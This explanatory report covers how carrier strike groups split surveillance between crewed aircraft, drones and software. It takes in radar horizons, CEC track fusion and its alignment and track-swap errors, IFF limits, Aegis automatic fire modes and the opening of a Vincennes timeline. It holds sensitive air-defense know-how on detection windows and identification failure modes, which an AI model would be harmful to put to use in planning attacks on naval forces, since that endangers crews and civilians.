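# Human–machine teaming in carrier strike group surveillance: how crewed and uncrewed aircraft divide the work

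## What a carrier strike group watches, and with which aircraft

A carrier strike group consists of an aircraft carrier, the aircraft that fly from it and the warships that escort it, all under one commander. In the United States Navy, a group usually has one nuclear-powered carrier, an air wing of about 60 to 70 aircraft, a handful of cruisers and destroyers, and often a submarine. A one-star admiral leads it, according to *Naval Aviation 2025*, a Naval Air Forces handbook. Britain, France and Italy deploy smaller groups of the same kind.

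Before the group can strike or defend itself, it has to know what is around it, and most of what it finds will be harmless. People and machines share this work, an arrangement known generally as human–machine teaming. Some of it happens between aircraft, when a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft work on the same task and pass data or orders to each other (crewed–uncrewed teaming). The rest happens at consoles, where software detects, merges and labels objects while people send out the aircraft, check the labels and decide what to do.

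A carrier strike group watches the air above the sea and the water below, as well as the surface. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) defines sea control as freedom to use a stretch of sea for some purpose and time, including the airspace above the surface and the water and seabed below. A Navy instruction on strike groups, *OPNAVINST 3501.316B* (2010), lists threats from all of these places, including anti-ship and ballistic missiles, attack aircraft, mines and torpedoes.

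Aircraft and missiles are fast, which leaves little time to respond to them. Ships are slow but numerous. *JP 3-32*, the US military's joint doctrine for operations at sea, describes them as detectable by a wide range of sensors but often hard to identify with enough certainty to attack, especially when they give off no distinctive radio or acoustic signals. Submarines are few but hard to find, partly because the way sound carries through water changes with season, weather and passing traffic. A submarine that nobody has located can hold up a fleet or a shipping route without firing. Locating it helps even if the rules forbid an attack, because it then threatens only the waters around its known position.

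### Organic and off-board aircraft

Some surveillance aircraft belong to the group. The military calls these aircraft *organic*. They are based on the group's ships, and its commander can order them into the air. Others fly from airfields ashore and normally take their tasks from another command. This report calls them *off-board*, while *JP 3-32* uses "nonorganic".

The table lists the main aircraft types. The Hawkeye's crew size and ceiling come from *E-2D Advanced Hawkeye*, a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the Navy's aircraft procurement command. Its endurance comes from a manufacturer's statement that Janes (2024) reported. The crew sizes, altitudes and flying times for the other aircraft are commonly quoted round figures, accurate enough to compare types but not to plan a flight.

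| Aircraft | Base | Crew aboard | Height and endurance | Main sensors | Who tasks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-2D Hawkeye (airborne radar and control) | Carrier | Five | Ceiling 37,000 ft; over eight hours with refuelling in flight | Long-range radar | Strike group |
| MH-60R helicopter | Carrier and escorts | Three | Low; about three hours | Radar, sonar on a cable, sonobuoys (floating microphones) | Strike group |
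| F/A-18E/F and F-35C fighters | Carrier | One or two | Up to about 50,000 ft; about two hours without refuelling | Radar, infrared, the pilot's eyes | Strike group |
| MQ-25 Stingray (tanker) | Carrier | None | Rated by the fuel it can hand over, more than 15,000 lb | Surveillance payload possible later | Strike group |
| P-8A Poseidon (patrol aircraft) | Ashore | Nine | Up to 41,000 ft; about four hours on station 1,200 nautical miles from base | Radar, cameras, sonobuoys | Fleet or theater command |
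| MQ-4C Triton | Ashore | None | About 50,000 ft; about a day | Radar, cameras, radio-signal receivers | Fleet or theater command |
| MQ-9B SeaGuardian | Ashore | None | Up to about 40,000 ft; a day or more, depending on load | Radar, cameras, optional sonobuoys | Its operator, often an allied service |

The strike group's own aircraft are mostly crewed and cannot fly as far or as long as the drones. The drones that can stay airborne for a day belong to organizations outside the strike group. The MQ-25 is an exception because it is uncrewed and based on the carrier, but its main job is to refuel other aircraft. Naval Air Forces mentions surveillance only as a payload that the MQ-25's modular design could accept. The aircraft helps the search indirectly by refueling fighters far from the ship, which lets them search farther away.

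### Height and warning time

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them. Beyond a certain distance a low object is therefore out of sight, however powerful the radar. The distance depends on the height of the antenna and the height of the target:

d ≈ 1.23 × (√antenna height + √target height)

Here d is in nautical miles (nmi) and both heights are in feet. The geometry of a sphere alone would give a factor of about 1.06. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers treat the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises the factor to 1.23.

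Take an anti-ship missile that skims the sea at 15 ft.

- From a ship's antenna at 50 ft, d ≈ 1.23 × (7.1 + 3.9), or about 13 nmi.
- From an E-2D at 25,000 ft, d ≈ 1.23 × (158.1 + 3.9), or about 200 nmi.
- From a Triton at 50,000 ft, d ≈ 1.23 × (223.6 + 3.9), or about 280 nmi.

At 600 knots, a reasonable round number for a subsonic missile, the missile covers ten nautical miles a minute. A ship that relies on its own radar has about 80 seconds between the moment it could first detect the missile and impact. With a Hawkeye overhead it has about 20 minutes, or about 30 minutes if the Hawkeye patrols 100 nautical miles out in the direction of the threat. A missile flying twice as fast would halve these times.

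These distances are upper limits for a standard atmosphere. The formula gives the distance at which the Earth stops blocking the view, but a radar may not be able to pick out a small missile against the waves that far away. The Triton's 280 nmi is only a geometric limit, because its sensors are used to build a picture of surface activity and it is not a missile-warning aircraft. Under some conditions, a layer of air traps radar energy within a few hundred feet of the sea and carries it well past the normal horizon. *JP 3-32* treats this effect, known as ducting, as something that can change where a commander places ships.

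For ships, area is the more useful quantity. The distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height, so the area within it grows in direct proportion to height. An antenna at 50 ft has about 240 square nautical miles of sea within its horizon, and one at 50,000 ft has about 240,000. If traffic is even, the higher antenna has, very roughly, a thousand times as many ships within its horizon. The main difficulty is then sorting the ships rather than seeing them, which is a large part of the reason for using classification software with a high-flying drone.

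Radar is of little use against a submerged submarine because it does not penetrate seawater to any useful depth, so aircraft have to put acoustic sensors in the water. The MH-60R hovers and lowers a sonar on a cable, and the P-8A drops sonobuoys. These physical limits produce a rough division of work even without a written doctrine. The Hawkeye watches the air, high drones and patrol aircraft watch the distant surface, helicopters and patrol aircraft listen for submarines, and fighters inspect whatever the others cannot identify.

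### From detection to action

A strike group goes through several steps from detecting an object to responding to it, though people often speak of them as one. A sensor *detects* something. Software or an operator joins successive detections into a *track*, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Software or an operator then *classifies* the object by determining what type it is, and *identifies* it by determining whose it is. A person with the authority then *decides* what to do, and a ship or aircraft *acts*.

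Classifying an aircraft by type does not always identify whose it is, because several countries fly the same fighters. Small drones are even harder to identify. Many friendly ones carry no IFF, the coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and *JP 3-32* describes some of them as similar or identical to the enemy's.

The doctrine ties these steps to distance from the ships. The surveillance area is the outermost, where the group tries to detect anything of possible military concern. The vital area is the innermost and reaches at least as far as the range from which the expected enemy could release a weapon. The classification, identification and engagement area lies between them. There the group must classify, identify and monitor every object it detects, and must stay able to escort, cover or attack it. The group does this to decide how to respond to each contact,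 and the right decision for nearly all of them is to leave them alone.

The width of that middle zone depends on the speed of the threat, the group's reaction time and how long the commander wants to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile aircraft can release missiles at 100 nmi and approaches at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. If the commander wants ten minutes to identify it and respond, the group must be tracking it by the time it is 180 nmi away. If it flies at 500 ft, a ship's radar with its antenna at 50 ft cannot detect it until it is about 36 nmi away, long after it could have fired. A Hawkeye flying over the group at 25,000 ft has line of sight to it at about 220 nmi. Near a coast the scheme may fail altogether, because the ships have to operate inside the enemy's weapon range from the start. *JP 3-32* calls for preplanned responses to contacts that first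 appear within the vital area.

### How much of each step a machine does

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the action out. Human factors researchers still use this division. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so asking only whether such a system is "automated" is too coarse.

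The paper described the degrees using a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. At the first point, a person does everything. At the fourth, the computer recommends one option. At the fifth, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the tenth, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

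For example, an unknown contact 180 nmi out might not answer an IFF interrogation. Acquisition is almost fully automatic, because the Hawkeye's radar sweeps without anyone steering it towards the contact. For analysis, software forms the track, merges it with reports from other sensors (track fusion) and may propose a label, which an operator can accept, change or try to check. Selection is mostly human. An officer weighs the track against known air traffic and perhaps sends a fighter to look. Action is mixed, because a pilot flies the fighter but a missile steers itself once someone has fired it.

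Three steps in the chain (tracking, classifying and identifying) fall within what Parasuraman and colleagues call analysis. An arrangement can therefore leave the decision entirely to an officer while machines supply nearly everything the officer knows about the contact. If the label is wrong, the officer may make a decision that suits the label but not the actual aircraft. The term "human-controlled" accurately describes the selection step in such an arrangement but gives very little information about how errors will arise.

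Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing a degree of automation mainly by its effects on the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people involved. Their secondary criteria were the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. In air defense, these considerations conflict. The risk that a mistaken shot will kill a friendly crew or a planeload of passengers is a reason to keep a person at the point of decision, but having only eighty seconds of warning is a reason to automate as much as possible.

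Researchers disagree about how far the model predicts behaviour, as opposed to describing a design. In a reply to a critique by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match real-life observations. They wanted research to move from constrained artificial settings towards real operating environments. Work in a warship's combat information center, where watchstanders follow the tracks and advise the captain, is very different from a laboratory task. It is therefore safest to use the four functions to describe where a machine does the work.

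*Automation bias* is an operator's tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss something because the machine did not report it. *Calibrated trust* means relying on the machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Suppose a classifier identifies large tankers correctly 95 times in 100 in calm weather, and small boats 60 times in 100 in rough weather. An operator who trusts it equally in both cases has miscalibrated trust, even if that level of trust suits its average performance. Too little trust is also a failure, because an operator who rechecks everything will run out of time.

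### Who commands the search

No single officer could follow all of this at once. During the Cold War the Navy divided command of a force at sea by the environment of the fighting, and delegated authority over each part to a warfare commander. According to CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, the aim was a command structure that could react quickly and survive attack.

In a carrier strike group, the air and missile defense commander normally works from the escort best equipped or most experienced for the task. The surface warfare commander defends against ships and the antisubmarine warfare commander against submarines. The head of the destroyer squadron usually fills either post, and one officer can hold both as sea combat commander when the workload allows. A separate commander, typically the head of the air wing, runs strike missions. Commanders may share a ship, with the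 air defense commander using a destroyer's radar while the antisubmarine commander uses its sonar, but only one of them may order the ship to move.

The strike group commander controls the warfare commanders mainly through *command by negation*, which allied navies call command by veto. A warfare commander takes the required action without waiting for permission and keeps the senior officer informed, and the senior officer steps in only to stop something. This resembles the sixth point on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with a human subordinate in the computer's place, and is used for much the same reason, that waiting for approval takes time the force may not have. The resemblance is limited because the admiral can ask a subordinate why a track looks hostile, and knows that officer's training and habits.

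These commanders can give orders directly to the group's own aircraft. The antisubmarine commander launches alert aircraft when a submarine contact appears, the surface commander launches them against hostile ships, and the air defense commander assigns fighters their patrol stations. But a P-8A flying from an airfield ashore belongs to another organisation, so under *JP 3-32* the antisubmarine commander identifies a requirement for its support and passes it to the commander above.

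When hunting submarines, patrol aircraft such as the P-8A often answer to the theater antisubmarine warfare commander, who directs the search across a whole region. The commander supports strike groups passing through, and they must coordinate their routes with the commander's office. Patrol aircraft are shared in this way because they are scarce, submarines move beyond any one group's area, and a P-8A under a single carrier's orders would be unavailable to other forces. The Triton's squadron serves a wider range of users, sending intelligence to fleet commanders and to the combatant commanders who run American operations across entire regions.

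A strike group that relies on a borrowed aircraft cannot be sure whether it will be there or where it will be looking. Operators can pass control of some drones, or of their sensors alone, from one station to another in flight, so in principle a ship could control a drone's camera while another station flies the drone. But a drone needs a nearly continuous radio connection to do its job. A crewed aircraft can usually continue its mission after losing contact, whereas a drone may only follow its programmed route home, leaving the group without the surveillance it was providing.

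## How Hawkeye, ships and fighters build one air picture

In the earlier example, an E-2D Hawkeye overhead can detect an unidentified aircraft approaching at 500 ft, 180 nautical miles out, but the ships cannot. Before an officer aboard a cruiser sees the aircraft's symbol on a display, computers have to process the Hawkeye's radar echoes, send the results over a radio network and work out whether the cruiser already has a track on the same aircraft. The symbol depends on a series of estimates, and an error in any of them can affect it.

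Sailors used to do much of this by eye. During the Vietnam War, engineers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which works on the Navy's air defense systems, put instruments aboard destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin to measure how well people could follow targets on radar screens. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) reports that observers could handle only a limited number of targets at once. APL responded by developing automatic detection and tracking in the 1970s, and software eventually took over this work for many Navy radars.

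### The Hawkeye's radar and its crew

A radar sends out pulses and measures the distance to an object by how long the echoes take to return. The direction of the beam gives the bearing. When an echo is stronger than a set threshold, the receiver registers a detection. Bath (2002), in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, calls detections anonymous because, to a first approximation, those from one aircraft look like those from any other. Tracking software groups detections that seem to come from one object into a track, estimates the object's position and velocity, and predicts where the next detection should fall. If one appears nearby, the software adds it to the track and repeats the cycle.

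The E-2D's radar, the AN/APY-9, has an antenna that rotates mechanically and can also steer its beam electronically. This lets the crew concentrate on the direction of a threat, which a simple rotating antenna does not allow.

Two of the five crew members fly the aircraft. In the back, a radar officer manages the sensors, an air control officer directs fighters, and a combat information center officer runs the mission. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), noted in its fiscal 2013 report that the new cockpit displays let the co-pilot work as a fourth operator.

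Hawkeye crews have traditionally done more of the tracking themselves than ships' crews have. According to Bath and colleagues, operators on the older E-2C interpreted the radar screen before declaring a target, then helped to track it. The radar measured each target infrequently, and between measurements an operator could use knowledge that the software lacked, such as what that aircraft was likely to do next.

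The E-2D's radar tracks better than its predecessor's, but DOT&E reported that in early tests the aircraft's mission system swapped the identification labels of aircraft that crossed or flew close together. This happened when the sky was crowded and changing quickly, so the crew had to relabel the tracks by hand when they had the least time. The extra work could overload them and make them lose sight of the wider situation.

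### Finished tracks and raw measurements

The Hawkeye can report the contact over two networks. One is Link 16, which ships, Hawkeyes and fighters all carry. It sends finished tracks, each giving the object's estimated position, course and speed, a track number, and an identity if someone has assigned one. Members of the network take turns to transmit in short time slots, in a pattern that repeats every 12 seconds. To save capacity, they agree on which member has the best track of an object, and only that member reports it. Every other member can then choose between its own track and the reported one. Members also broadcast their own positions, so a pilot can see where friendly aircraft are without using radar.

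Each member of the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares its radar's readings of range, bearing and elevation, along with the replies to its IFF interrogations. Staff at APL, which conceived the system, described it in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). A processor aboard every member runs the same calculations on the shared data, so they all produce practically the same tracks with the same track numbers. This requires a far better radio connection than Link 16 provides. CEC members aim a narrow beam at one partner at a time, and atomic clocks synchronize their schedules to within microseconds.

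By 2018, more than 140 Navy ships, aircraft and Marine Corps ground units had Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), according to the preface to a reprint of Bath's article (2018). A U.S. Department of Defense acquisition report (2023) also lists shipboard versions for Australia and Japan. The carrier's fighters are not part of the CEC network, but they get its tracks when a ship relays them over Link 16.

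Sending raw measurements takes less capacity per update than sending full tracks. Bath counted six numbers in a measurement, three coordinates and the likely error in each, and 33 in a full track. A track needs more because it covers velocity as well as position, its errors depend on one another, and the receiver has to know how far the estimate may lag behind a turning target. Link 16 keeps its messages to about six numbers by replacing most of the error information with a single coarse grade.

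A coarse grade, however, does not show how accurate the track is in each direction. The receiver also cannot undo the smoothing that the sender has applied. Predicting where an aircraft will be at the next radar sweep calls for light smoothing, whereas scheduling the launch of a long-range missile calls for heavy smoothing. With raw measurements, the receiver could apply whichever the task needs.

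Delay adds to the error. Bath compared a network that passes on a radar's data every two seconds with one that does so every 12 seconds. In the slower network, a user may have to predict a target's position 14 seconds ahead instead of two. The region that contains the target with 99 percent confidence becomes about three times as wide if the measurements are accurate to 1,200 ft, and about five times as wide if they are accurate to 30 ft. As a rough illustration, an aircraft that starts a 2 g turn just after a report can be 40 m from its predicted position after two seconds, and nearly 2 km from it after 14.

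### Aligning, associating and combining

The software must align the sensors before it can combine their reports into one track per object. Each sensor measures from its own position, with slight errors in its north and level references. An error of 0.15 degrees in an antenna's heading shifts the reported position of an object 100 nautical miles away by about 500 m. CEC's alignment process, which engineers call gridlock, compares where different sensors place the same objects, estimates the constant differences and removes them.

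The software then *associates* reports with objects. It draws a region around each track's predicted position and another around the new measurement, each large enough to contain the true position with, say, 99 percent confidence. If the regions overlap, the measurement may belong to the track. Large regions may include reports from neighbouring aircraft, and two tracks can then exchange aircraft, an error called a *track swap*. If the designer makes the regions very small to prevent this, the software may split one aircraft's reports between two tracks, producing a *dual track*.

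Finally, the software *combines* the reports, giving the more accurate ones more weight. If two sensors place an object at x₁ and x₂ along some line, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard method weights each position by the inverse of its squared error (its variance):

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the unknown aircraft has come close enough for the cruiser's radar to track it with an error of 100 m, compared with 300 m for the Hawkeye. The cruiser's measurement then gets nine times the weight of the Hawkeye's. If the cruiser puts the aircraft at 40,000 m and the Hawkeye puts it at 40,200 m, the combined position is 40,020 m. The combined error is √9,000, or about 95 m.

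Combining data from two radars can locate a target much more precisely and keep its track going when one radar loses it for a while. An improvement from 100 m to 95 m would hardly justify a radio network, but the gain can be much larger when the radars view the target from well-separated directions. A modern radar can measure distance to within about 20 ft, according to Bath, but is much less accurate in direction, so the region of uncertainty around a target is thin along the line of sight and wide across it. The two radars' regions cross, and combining them can shrink the uncertainty by a factor of ten or more.

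The formula assumes that the errors are random and that both reports concern the same aircraft. With random errors alone, the two reports would typically differ by √(100² + 300²), or about 316 m, and a test designed to accept 99 percent of pairs from the same aircraft would allow a separation of up to about 820 m. If the Hawkeye's data also have an uncorrected alignment error of 500 m, roughly 15 percent of those pairs fail the test.

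More precise tracking makes this problem worse. If each sensor averages its reports until the random errors fall to 30 m and 90 m, the test's limit tightens to about 250 m, but averaging doesn't reduce the 500 m offset. Nearly every comparison then fails, and the display shows a single aircraft as two.

The same offset can attach an identity to the wrong track. For example, the cruiser might be tracking a friendly fighter and an unknown aircraft flying 600 m apart. The Hawkeye interrogates both by IFF, and only the fighter replies. If the alignment error shifts the reply 500 m towards the unknown aircraft, the reply appears only 100 m from that aircraft's track. Software that chooses the nearest track will then label the unknown aircraft friendly and leave the fighter without a reply. With the original random errors of 100 m and 300 m, the software would make this mistake about one time in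 six without the offset and about three times in four with it. Real systems also use altitude, velocity and track history, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate of any system's error rate.

Bath considered swaps the more dangerous error. If two tracks swap aircraft after someone has labelled one hostile and the other friendly, a missile fired at the hostile track goes to the friendly aircraft, and the hostile one is not hit. Dual tracks can lead a ship to fire two salvos at one target. They also weaken operators' confidence in the picture, because operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there.

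When the Navy tested the E-2D's version of CEC in 2012 and 2013, DOT&E found that alignment errors between members seriously degraded the system's ability to keep their tracks identical. Dual tracks were well above historical levels. The office rated this version "not operationally effective" and inferior to the one in the E-2C.

### Firing at a target below the horizon

A long-range air defense missile flies most of the way on guidance from a ship, and its own seeker takes over near the end. The ship has to know the target's position accurately enough to guide the missile to where the seeker can find the target. A Link 16 track that is 12 seconds old may be too inaccurate for this if the target is turning, though a crew can still use it to know where to look. CEC's measurements are accurate and recent enough for the ship to guide a missile at a target its own radar has never detected.

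A ship relying on its own radar could not start to engage the aircraft approaching at 500 ft until it was about 36 nautical miles away, or four and a half minutes from passing overhead at 480 knots. With the Hawkeye's measurements, the ship can engage it out to the full range of the missile. CEC can also simply direct the ship's radar to the exact spot to search. The radar can then concentrate its energy there and find the target earlier than in a normal sweep.

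The Navy first fired missiles in both ways in June 1994 near Puerto Rico. In the first engagement on remote data, the cruiser USS Anzio fired at a high-flying drone using measurements from another cruiser, USS Cape St. George. Testers had put Anzio in a non-reporting mode so that it had to rely on the other ship. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes this target as relatively easy. Later drones skimmed the sea behind heavy jamming, and the missiles came within lethal distance in "almost all cases". The account, which comes from the laboratory that designed the system, does not give the number of shots or misses.

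The SM-2 missiles in those tests homed on the reflection of a radar beam that the firing ship pointed at the target, so the ship needed a line of sight to the target at the end of the flight. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar transmitter, so the ship no longer needs that line of sight. The Navy's name for the combination of E-2D, CEC, Aegis and SM-6 is Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air.

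Independent evidence for the Hawkeye's part in this is weaker than for the ships' part. In early 2001, CEC ran for four hours with 11 members and 800 to 1,000 tracks, over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) reports that the Navy's operational testers judged the shipboard version effective and suitable after that year's trials. DOT&E's programme summary *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, written while the results of the airborne version's 2004 tests were still under review, reported that the shipboard version still had problems working with combat systems and data links, which kept operators from getting the full benefit. After tests in 2008, DOT&E still considered the shipboard version effective, but expected faults in tracking and engagement to continue until the Navy had a better way of correlating tracks.

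In 2013, the airborne version of CEC could use the E-2D's radar data only after the aircraft's mission computer had formed a track from them. DOT&E recommended removing this step. According to Bath's analysis, sharing measurements lets a radar lower its detection threshold for a target that another member is already tracking. A Hawkeye that must first form its own track cannot contribute the faint echoes that this would reveal. DOT&E also calculated that a Hawkeye had a 94 percent chance of completing a typical five-hour mission without a mission-ending failure of its CEC hardware, which was below the Navy's requirement.

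After a repeat test in June 2019, DOT&E thought some of the earlier faults might be gone but could not judge effectiveness. The testers had failed to record CEC data aboard the aircraft in two events, flown targets at the wrong heights and used the wrong IFF mode. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* says the Navy took no action that year on DOT&E's recommendation to test the E-2D version further. DOT&E also had too little data to judge the latest Aegis version, which the Navy planned to test aboard a cruiser in fiscal 2026.

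### How a track gets an identity

Combining measurements shows where an aircraft is and how it is moving, but not whose it is. The most direct evidence of ownership comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder automatically replies to a coded radio signal. Civil air traffic control also uses some IFF modes, which give a flight's assigned code or its altitude. Mode 5, the current military mode, encrypts both the signal and the reply and ties them to the time, so an enemy cannot record a reply and use it later. It can also transmit an aircraft's individual identity and position.

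A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners do not carry Mode 5 and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong cryptographic key. Suppose 40 friendly aircraft and one hostile are in the air, and each friendly transponder fails to answer one interrogation in 40. Each time the ship interrogates them all, on average one friendly aircraft will be silent along with the hostile one. The interrogating ship's equipment can also fail. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had trouble with both IFF and Link 16 when it shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

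A flight path gives further clues. An aircraft that climbs along a published airway at a normal speed is probably an airliner, but one that descends towards the carrier outside any airway needs a closer look. Such clues matter a lot because CEC handles only radar and IFF data. As Grant pointed out, the force often had to infer a threat when an aircraft was not a known friend and was behaving suspiciously.

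Radio emissions could help, because the frequency and pulse pattern of an aircraft's radar often reveal its type, but matching the signal to a track is difficult. If a receiver measures only a signal's direction, an error of two degrees amounts to about six nautical miles at a distance of 180, and several aircraft may be in that space. In 2002, Grant judged the standard shipboard receiver, the AN/SLQ-32, too inaccurate for confident matching in real time. He also described a way to recognise an aircraft's type by measuring its main structural parts with high-resolution radars from several angles at once. If these methods leave doubt and time allows, a controller can call the aircraft by radio or send a fighter to look.

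### Aegis rules and modes

Aegis can assign many identities without waiting for an operator. Its crew enters if–then rules, called *doctrine statements*, that apply an action to every track that meets certain conditions. To give an invented example, a statement could label a track "assumed hostile" if it is within 60 nautical miles, below 1,000 ft, approaching at more than 400 knots and without a valid Mode 5 reply. Other statements can order an IFF interrogation or begin an engagement. The crew normally prepares and tests the statements in advance, the captain approves them, and the watch team activates those that suit the situation.

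CEC can apply identification rules across a whole force. An operator on one designated ship enters them at a console, and every member's processor applies them to the shared tracks. Ships are then less likely to label the same aircraft differently, but if a rule uses a badly chosen speed or boundary, they will all mislabel it.

The Navy publishes little about how Aegis ships set their engagement rules. Public descriptions commonly distinguish four levels of control, though the names vary.

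| Mode | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and calculates an intercept | Selects the target and orders the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Picks out tracks that meet a rule and prepares a firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Automatic (Auto-SM) | Carries out more of the preparation | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
| Automatic special (Auto-Special) | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Can stop the engagement |

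The captain decides which modes the ship may use, subject to the rules of engagement. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf, orders mode changes, and console operators carry them out. They can also inhibit firing altogether. A mode can apply to a single rule, so a ship might allow automatic fire against sea-skimming missiles in one sector while people handle everything else.

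On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale, semi-automatic control is close to the fifth point, where a computer acts if a person approves. Auto-Special is close to the sixth, where it acts unless a person vetoes it in time. If a ship first detects a missile about 80 seconds before impact, that person may have only a few seconds to veto. In practice, much of the human judgement in Auto-Special goes into writing the rule and choosing when to switch it on.

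### What people do, and what they can see

Under most conditions, people still make the final identification and decide whether to fire. Bath and colleagues wrote in 2005 that people still made most identification decisions in the military, and that automated systems, including CEC, generally provided an input to those decisions. They added that a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq had called for more human involvement in identification. Their main argument for human involvement was that people can use information without a fixed format, such as a voice report over the radio, while software can use it only after someone has put it into mathematical form.

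People also maintain the picture. The Hawkeye's crew chooses where to fly and how to use the radar, and corrects labels that the software has swapped. Aboard ship, watchstanders investigate dual tracks and conflicting identities. People do very little of the alignment, association and combination. When CEC entered service, it needed no additional operator and could run by itself, apart from starting and stopping the network.

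An operator who doubts a CEC track can check some of the information behind it. According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, most operator stations could display the sensors contributing to a track, the track's history and the rules in force. A track that depends on a single distant radar, for example, deserves more caution than one that four ships are measuring.

The list of sensors does not show whether the software grouped their reports correctly. Operators can see a dual track as two symbols moving together, but a swap can leave two smooth tracks with plausible histories, each carrying the other's identity. A designer who loosens the association test to remove dual tracks may therefore introduce swaps that operators cannot notice.

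Agreement from a second ship also provides less confirmation than it seems to. If a cruiser's crew asks a destroyer's crew whether they also have a track as hostile, and both ships take their tracks and rules from CEC, the answer repeats the cruiser's calculation. A pilot's visual report or a reply on the radio would be real confirmation because it comes from outside the network. APL's engineers described firing on another ship's data as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning it works just like firing on their own ship's data. Operators have less to learn, but they are also reminded less that the target's position depends on another ship's radar and on the alignment between the two ships.

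### Upgrades in 2025 and 2026

Recent upgrades mostly increase what the machines can detect and how much data they share. In April 2026, ASDNews (2026) carried Lockheed Martin's announcement that it had completed flight tests, with Northrop Grumman, of a new digital receiver, exciter and recorder for the E-2D. Lockheed claims its product improves detection and tracking and helps commanders make decisions faster. The Navy is also updating the aircraft's software, and in late 2023 it tested a version called DSSC-4 with a land-based Aegis test site at Wallops Island, Virginia, according to DOT&E.

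The newest Aegis destroyers combine Baseline 10 software with the SPY-6 radar. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the first of them, USS Jack H. Lucas, took no part in the Missile Defense Agency's flight tests in fiscal 2025. The agency planned its first flight tests with the ship for fiscal 2026, including an attempted intercept. In March 2025, the agency and the Navy used another Aegis upgrade to track a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulate an SM-6 engagement. Targets this fast leave less time for a person to approve each shot, which strengthens the case for the more automatic modes.

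CEC Increment II may be the change that most directly affects identification. According to DOT&E, the Navy intends it to connect more members and to support surface and electronic warfare as well as air defense. If it can match radio emissions to tracks, software will be able to suggest a track's aircraft type from evidence that an operator now often has to piece together. The Navy began drafting the test plan for the increment's first phase in fiscal 2024.

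## The USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the experiments it prompted

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly for seven minutes. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code, while people in the combat information center reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. They made this error with the right data on their consoles, unlike in a track swap, where software gives operators a wrong picture.

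Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the fullest account of those minutes. He led the US military's inquiry, and his team compared the tapes from the ship's computers with the crew's testimony.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes had reached the region in May, during the Iran–Iraq War. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, and American commanders afterwards told their captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

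Recent experience also suggested that an aircraft challenged by a ship was usually military. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the area challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. But aircraft over the Gulf were very often civilian, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani control center in one week of July.

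That morning the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 0643 UTC. One of the cruiser's two guns jammed at 0650, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late, at 0647, and was flying towards the ships. It stayed inside an airway 20 nautical miles wide, a little over three miles from the center line.

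| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 nmi away; civilian code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 nmi; 2,500 ft and climbing | The identification supervisor has looked for it in the airline schedule |
| 0650 | 34 nmi; 6,160 ft; 334 knots; civilian code only | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; another operator tags the track "F-14" on a large screen |
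| 0651 | 29 nmi; 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 nmi unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 0652 | 20 nmi; about 10,000 ft and climbing | The captain holds fire; some of the crew later recall a falling altitude |
| 0653 | 16 nmi; 11,230 ft; 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain's air defense adviser |
| 0654 | Launch at 10 nmi, 12,950 ft and 385 knots; impact at 8 nmi and 13,500 ft | The ship later reports a target at 7,800 ft, descending, at 445 knots |

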